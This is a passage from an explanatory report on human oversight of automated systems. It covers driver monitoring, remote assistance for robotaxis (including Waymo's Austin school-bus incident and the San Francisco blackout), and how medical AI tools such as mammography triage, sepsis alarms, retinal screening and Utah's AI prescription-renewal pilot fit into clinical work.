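The true level is probably lower. Only 1.7% of the invited owners completed the survey, and most of those were men over 60. The system also usually switches itself back on each time the car starts, so some owners may simply not have bothered to turn it off. DriverFocus also works during ordinary driving, and someone who paid for hands-free driving in order to relax might resent the same alerts more.

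Some of the complaints suggest that drivers misunderstand what counts as distraction. Cox and colleagues asked drivers what they had been doing when they received an alert but did not feel distracted, and 37% mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. The system should catch these glances. Explaining this to drivers might reduce their annoyance without making the monitor less strict.

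Lockouts are harder for drivers to accept. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports on an earlier IIHS survey in which a slim majority of Tesla Autopilot and General Motors Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. Yet most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose. In another survey, IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, drivers readily accepted several kinds of monitoring, and more preferred hands-on systems than hands-free ones.

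A driver who hears no alert may conclude that they are paying enough attention, so a lax monitor could encourage overtrust. These surveys did not test this, which would require comparing strict and lax versions of the same system.

Overtrust is common among owners. Mueller and colleagues surveyed owners of three makes of Level 2 car and found that 12% to 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The more comfortable owners also did more things unrelated to driving. Owners of all three makes thought such activities were safer with the automation on than when driving by hand. Advertising and the kind of person who buys each make could explain some of the gap between makes, so the gap is not proof that hands-free driving causes overtrust.

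Steering design may also matter. Some cars have shared steering, which lets the driver adjust the steering slightly without switching the automation off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. That is only a stated intention. BlueCruise also allows shared steering, but neither Ford driver used it before the crashes.

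There is less evidence about the wider public, since the surveys asked owners and drivers about cars they might use themselves, rather than asking people who share the road with those cars. Inattentive drivers have, however, become a political issue. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a lawmaker called on the US vehicle safety agency to act on misuse of Tesla's systems.

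Cars are taking over more of the driving. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that Ford plans to launch a second generation of BlueCruise in 2027 that can drive from a motorway's on-ramp to its off-ramp under the driver's supervision. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks when using a carmaker's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than when using its older one. If the same happens with BlueCruise, the new version will need stricter driver monitoring than the old one, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

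## Remote helpers for driverless cars

A Level 4 robotaxi doesn't need an attentive driver, but when its software has low confidence in what to do, it can request help from people in distant offices. These agents might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a badly parked lorry. Until 2026, many passengers had probably never heard of these agents.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

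SAE's taxonomy defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle while its own system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Remote monitoring means watching vehicles for signs of trouble without waiting for a request.

If the connection drops, a remotely driven car loses its driver, whereas an assisted car loses only advice and should still be able to stop safely. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) writes that one of Aurora's driverless lorries should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers its request. Markey's office published the letter with replies from six other companies.

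The letters show that companies mix these roles. Agents at Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, wait for requests and do not watch particular cars. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but advise a car only when it requests help. Tesla's staff normally assist, but as a last resort they may take control of a stationary or barely moving car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

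### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry unloading in its lane, and its software cannot determine whether the lorry is about to move. According to the company's letter, the software sends a request, and a dispatch system assigns it to a free agent who has passed a certification test for that type of request. The agent studies the scene, answers a question or proposes a path, and then returns to the pool of free agents. The software accepts the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

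Remote helpers take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's request, and Waymo reports that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before the answer arrives. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the last passenger left the car dirty.

The handover to a remote agent is much narrower than a Level 3 takeover, in which the driver suddenly becomes responsible for everything. The agent receives a single question and doesn't have to control a moving car. But the agent knows less about the situation than someone in the car would, and depends on the software to send the right question.

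### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. State law required other traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

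The question combined two facts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The software could not distinguish between the two. Separate questions might have led the agent to look specifically for the lights and stop arms.

The wrong "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, a much more serious mistake than a wrong "yes", which would have kept the car waiting a little longer. A more cautious design could require a second agent to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus starts moving again.

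Waymo stresses in its letter that its cars can refuse bad advice. That protection works best when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check the path against what its sensors detect. It is weaker when the agent answers a question of fact, because the car sends such questions only when its own data leave some doubt. In Austin the software had stopped the car, but a one-word answer from an agent was enough for it to start moving again. The software followed the agent's answer, which is the reverse of automation bias, the usual worry about human oversight.

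The passing cars may also have misled the agent by making it look as if the bus's signals were off, but the NTSB has not established whether they did. Other traffic is a poor guide. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Austin's schools had recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Despite that article's title, the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

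### Incidents after the software fix

Waymo already had a separate problem with school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove round a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers traced a series of such incidents to a software change. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car could stop for a bus, wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way, and move off to clear the road. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and formally recalled the software in December.

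The fix did not end the incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the fix. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not blamed remote agents for them, and one wrong answer in January is not evidence that agents caused the rest. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

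Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that it has fixed a fault. He estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. But Waymo had said it believed its update made the cars better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Settling the dispute would require counts of how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

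### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the seven companies in February 2026. His findings, in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), show how much practice varies without federal standards.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
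| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140; at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Only at 2 mph, to clear a fast road | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other companies require US licences, although Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

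Markey's report treats the delays as a serious risk. At 35 mph (56 km/h), a car travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the picture takes that long to reach a remote driver and the command takes as long to return, the car covers about 8 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but identifies no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

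A stopped car travels no distance while it waits for an answer, but the scene around it can change. Far more can change in the seconds an agent spends looking and answering than in a quarter of a second of transmission. In Austin, a car passed the bus between the question and the answer. One question in the report is whether that agent lacked a US licence or received outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the driverless car drove past, so it isn't clear that a domestic workforce or a faster connection would have prevented the mistake.

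None of the seven companies would disclose how often its agents intervene. Waymo argues, fairly, that the raw number of requests is misleading because the car resolves most of them itself. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but those percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

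### Seventy agents

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is in use at once.

Waymo would need to employ more than 70 agents to keep 70 on duty around the clock. That coverage takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so at 40 hours each the company would need about 294 people, and more to cover leave and training.

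The same figure shows that people are not secretly driving the cars. Waymo's fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week. If the cars average 20 mph, they spend about 200,000 hours on the road, or 17 hours for every hour that an agent is on duty, and one agent cannot drive 17 cars at once.

But the agents could still be helping often. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they could give about 1.4 million a week, or one for every 3 miles driven. Waymo's figures don't show how close the true number is to that maximum.

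### When many cars ask at once

One agent can serve dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

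Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some officials later described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve the car.

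A simple queue shows how quickly such a system can go from working well to failing. Suppose 20 agents can each answer two of these requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, 30 requests arrive each minute at random times, and the average wait for an agent is about a second.

Now suppose a blackout raises the rate to 50 a minute. The queue grows according to

Q = (λ − nμ)t and W = Q / (nμ)

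where Q is the number of cars waiting after t minutes, λ is the number of requests a minute, n is the number of agents, μ is how many requests each agent answers a minute, and W is the wait facing the next car. Ten more cars join the queue each minute than leave it. After 8 minutes, 80 cars are waiting and the next one faces a two-minute delay. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the delay is seven and a half minutes. Even if demand then returns to normal, the agents need another half hour to clear the backlog.

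In this example, demand rose by only two-thirds. Real queues are more complicated because a car already waiting sends no new request, while a car blocking a junction may cause others to send theirs. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order may be a poor way to clear a jam. An agent might have to free the car at the front first.

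Smith, a legal scholar, argues that a car may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it waits for help in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop. A Level 4 system should reach a safe state without help, and waiting at a busy junction is not safe.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from San Francisco's emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders during the blackout. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

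Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. Asking before crossing a dark junction is cautious for a single car, but when hundreds of cars asked at once, they blocked streets that ambulances needed. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the example above, cutting requests by a fifth would stop the queue from growing.

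Neither change helps if the cars lose their connection altogether. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, disputed that the blackout was unusual, saying "California loses power all the time."

### Whether hidden help damages trust

Waymo had published an explanation of remote assistance in 2024, but the practice was little known. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some agents worked overseas. Futurism reports that Peña declined to say how many, and that claims spread online that the cars were not autonomous at all. Politicians from both parties raised concerns, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, had faced similar criticism over its remote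 staff in 2023.

Waymo published its figure of 70 agents about two weeks after the hearing. It had also been slow to release its count of stoppages during the blackout, which it first withheld as confidential and then disclosed three weeks later. In March it apologised to San Francisco's supervisors for the disruption but declined to give them its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

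There is good reason to expect human help to reassure people, because a remote agent can help in unexpected situations, the most common concern in the London poll. A clinician's presence also attracted patients in the rash survey, but that clinician was in the room, whereas a passenger cannot see a remote agent or tell whether one is available.

The outcry suggests instead that people feel deceived when they discover that workers help a machine they thought worked alone. Waymo's letter promotes its system as a way to eliminate human errors such as distraction and fatigue. Someone who chose a robotaxi for that reason could reasonably be annoyed to learn that a tired agent might still give the car a wrong answer.

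Neither the London poll nor the rash survey covered remote agents, so they support the first reading only indirectly. Online claims and senators' complaints are weak evidence for the second reading, because they show what angered some people rather than how passengers in general reacted. Much of the political criticism also concerned foreign staff, licences and cybersecurity, and a company could use remote help without raising all these objections.

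An experiment could separate the effect of remote help from the effect of hiding it. Researchers could describe a robotaxi service to two randomly assigned groups, mention its remote agents to only one, and ask both how much they trust the service. Comparing the answers would show whether the help itself reassures people. Researchers could then tell the uninformed group that the company had left the agents out, and ask both groups again. If the uninformed group now trusted the service less than the other group, the difference would show how much trust is lost by disclosing the agents late.

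Driverless cars that use remote help can have a good safety record. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. Because that record reflects the combined performance of the cars and remote agents, it doesn't show how many crashes the agents prevented or how much harm their mistakes caused.

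### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since driverless testing began there in 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also report when vehicles become immobilised, and the state can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

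Another rule requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations starting July 1*. That should prevent a repeat of the 53-minute call, but a prompt answer does not guarantee that someone will move the car, which is what the ambulance crew needed.

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on agents' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting, and that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. A revised bill in the District of Columbia goes further on staffing. It would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles limit remote operators' hours, set ratios of operators to cars and require them to have a driving licence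 (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

A fixed ratio would be easy to enforce but hard to choose. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary afternoon but far too few in a blackout. A company whose cars seldom need help could also safely employ fewer agents than one whose cars need it often. A legal paper by Matthew Wansley, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), argues that regulators should uncover unreasonable risks early while leaving companies some flexibility. Regulators could, for example, require each company to show how long its cars would wait if requests suddenly doubled.

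Some other countries define the remote human's role in law. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during driverless journeys. China is considering an amendment to its national traffic law that would assign responsibility when a self-driving car breaks the rules, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026).

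## Fitting medical AI into clinical routine

Unlike the remote agents employed to assist robotaxis, the people who back up medical AI usually have patients of their own. A hospital therefore has to decide whom the software should interrupt, when, and with what information. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | What passes to whom | Time to respond | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The AI's opinion of a scan, to a radiologist | Usually days | The radiologist |
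| Triage | A risk score, which sets how many radiologists read the scan | Usually days | The AI sets the amount of scrutiny; radiologists judge the scan |
| Alarm | A warning about a patient, to a nurse or doctor busy with others | Minutes to hours | The doctor |
| Acting alone within limits | Only the cases the AI declines, to a doctor | Depends on the case | The AI, unless it declines |

### One radiologist or two

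Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that a consensus meeting usually makes the final decision when the two disagree or both suspect cancer. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, and many programmes are short of radiologists, so the second reading is an obvious place to save time.

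The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per scan (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The trial measured a reduction of 44%.

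The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

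| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference and the trial does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded. The trial therefore supports halving the readings on most scans without a large loss of safety.

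The statistically significant gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have harmed the women who had them. The expert panel thinks most of the benefit is real, because the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which supports the panel's view.

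The main risk in this handover is that the software gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer. A single radiologist then reads that scan, knowing that the software rated it low and that no colleague will look again. An earlier study by Balta and colleagues was more cautious and gave single readings only to scans scoring 1 to 7. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reports that this would have cut the workload by about a third without missing any cancer that screening had found.

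Other programmes keep the human and machine opinions apart for longer. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a scan with a high enough AI score then went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, the software had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they recorded a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use the AI, so its comparison is weaker than MASAI's.

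The German safety net resembles the order patients preferred in the eye-clinic experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, in which the doctor judged before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Women in the MASAI trial did not know which kind of reading they had received, so the trial cannot show whether women being screened care about this order. Its results concern only safety and workload.

### A sepsis alarm that goes through a nurse

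Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automatic warnings about deteriorating patients, but the alarms wore staff out and did not improve outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). For its new system, Sepsis Watch, Duke sent the alerts to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital.

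Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Its model updates every patient's risk once an hour, and a separate check every five minutes finds patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital sees a black card for a patient who meets the criteria or a red one for a patient at high risk. The nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse tracks the tests and treatments due within three and six hours. No patient goes on the treatment list until the physician confirms the diagnosis.

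*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that about 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 more were at high risk. That implies about 21 calls a day, or nearly one an hour.

The nurse checks what the emergency staff know and have done before calling the physician, who therefore receives more than an alarm. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians a few months after the launch. One nurse described opening each call with a detail from the patient's record to show that it was "not like, a cold call". A physician in the middle of a resuscitation could not answer, so the nurse might wait an hour or two. Physicians also complained that the calls interrupted them and often gave them no new information.

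One physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The complaint was probably justified, because the hospital's definition of sepsis, set out in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, includes an order for blood cultures. Doctors order these when they suspect an infection, so some alarms were partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion.

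These papers describe how Duke built and ran the system but do not establish that it saved lives. A similar alarm in two other emergency departments provides better evidence on outcomes. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* found that after the departments introduced the alarm, the share of patients receiving the full recommended treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points and the hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported passing on the concern to a doctor or other prescriber in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Their calls may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have been more likely to call about the patients who looked sickest. The study compared periods before and after the alarm was introduced, so other improvements in care could account for part of the fall in deaths.

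### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered its own sepsis prediction model to hospitals across the United States. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays.

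The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, about one in eight, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843, so the alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 alerts. Staff who ignored these alerts would have judged their reliability fairly accurately.

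The model's overall accuracy was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Duke, by contrast, trained its model on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and tested it on patients from 2018. It also ran the model silently before any nurse saw an alert, which lets a hospital discover that an alarm is poor before staff learn to ignore it.

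The comparison doesn't prove that Duke's alarm was better for patients. The two hospitals defined sepsis differently, and Wong and colleagues tested the Epic model's predictions without studying how staff responded to them. Building a local model is slow; Duke's took more than two years. Epic released a revised version of its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

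### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors catch the damage early. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes, assessed the pictures themselves and sent them to an ophthalmologist, who could take weeks to reply. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses varied in how well they could judge the pictures.

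Google's software for grading diabetic retinopathy was expected to give a result within minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's screening programme. The software found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the human graders found 74%. But the test included only images clear enough to grade.

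Beede and colleagues then watched the software at work in 11 clinics. Few had a room dark enough for patients' pupils to widen, and the software rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838 images. Its designers had made it reject unclear images to avoid mistakes, but under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see an eye specialist, sometimes at a hospital an hour away. Nurses who could see that part of the picture looked healthy found this frustrating, and some discouraged patients from taking part. Uploads were also slow. One clinic lost its internet connection for two hours and screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

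None of this contradicted the laboratory result, but the clinics needed a plan for the images that the test had left out. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the remedy, in which a specialist would review an unclear image alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, and regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme still referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included unclear images and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease. Checking every image takes up specialists' time, and the software was used because specialists were scarce, so the checks make more sense as a trial safeguard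 than as a permanent arrangement.

In April 2018, the US FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinopathy system that works without a specialist and tells primary care staff whether to refer the patient. In its main trial, by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it. It produced a result for 96% of patients, which suggests that staff can manage image quality when they have training, a suitable camera and the chance to try again.

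Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The AI examination removed one appointment, but only 64% of those with an abnormal result went on to see an eye doctor. Attendance also shows that patients accepted the examination, not that they trusted it.

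### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and agreed to let software make a treatment decision. Its pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) allows a chatbot to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners but no controlled substances. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose.

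To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software checks a database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and the company must give them a direct way to refer the renewal to one of the company's physicians.

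The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press accounts differ on these terms. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions for each class of drug, which would mean far more checking. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would mean much less. The agreement permits written amendments, so the plan may have changed. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal.

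The state has published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The software passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Overall, physicians agreed with the software in about 85 of every 100 cases and thought it too cautious in 9 of the other 15.

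Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first or a second physician found 97% of recommendations appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, which could only raise the agreement rate, so 91% is the fairer figure.

A more serious weakness of agreement as a measure of safety is that the physicians judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed this problem by examining whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The slides also report an independent evaluation, which matters because the reviewing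 physicians work with Doctronic.

The numbers of patients reviewed are small for judging rare harms. If reviewers find no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/250, or about 1 in 80. If they still find none after 1,250 patients, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 400. Sampling in phase three would catch few dangerous renewals. If the software handled 2,000 renewals a month and two of them were dangerous, a 5% to 10% sample would find one about every five to ten months, after some 10 to 20 had gone through. Complaints and reports from pharmacists would have to reveal the rest.

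In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that every renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both can be true. The safety question is whether the software misses more problems than ordinary renewals do, and the pilot's published results do not include that comparison.

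In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That answers the objection for phase one but not for the later phases, which are the reason for running the pilot. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

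The results so far do not measure patients' trust. The agreement calls for customer surveys in phase three, when most patients would no longer have a physician's review. The company could not tell from those surveys whether losing the review had changed patients' trust unless it had also surveyed patients in phase one. Doctronic says that many patients come back to renew other prescriptions, but they may return because the service is quick or their own doctor is hard to reach.

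### What made clinicians follow or ignore the tools

At Duke, the nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did. The nurses had received thorough in-person training, and the team that introduced the system had given them data on its success. The physicians had heard about it in meetings and by email. Several physicians said they would trust it more if they heard about cases it had caught and they had missed.

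Feedback on results is therefore a plausible reason for the nurses' greater trust, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Three of the eight nurses interviewed had helped to develop the system, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses also used the tool themselves, whereas the physicians mainly encountered it through phone calls. The physicians already thought about sepsis constantly, so they had less to gain from the tool, and their lower trust may have been well calibrated for their own department.

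A human contact helped somewhat. One physician compared the nurses to air traffic controllers who gather information and pass it to the right people. But the nurses worked outside the emergency department, and one nurse said the physicians did not know who they were, which made it hard to press for antibiotics. Early on, some physicians also worried that the calls could expose them to lawsuits. A contact the physicians already knew might have had more influence.

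Local validation had a less visible effect on trust. The hospital showed staff how well the model performed, but nurses and physicians said they lacked the knowledge to assess it, and they judged the model by the cases they saw. Local testing may therefore build trust mainly by preventing false alarms that would damage it.

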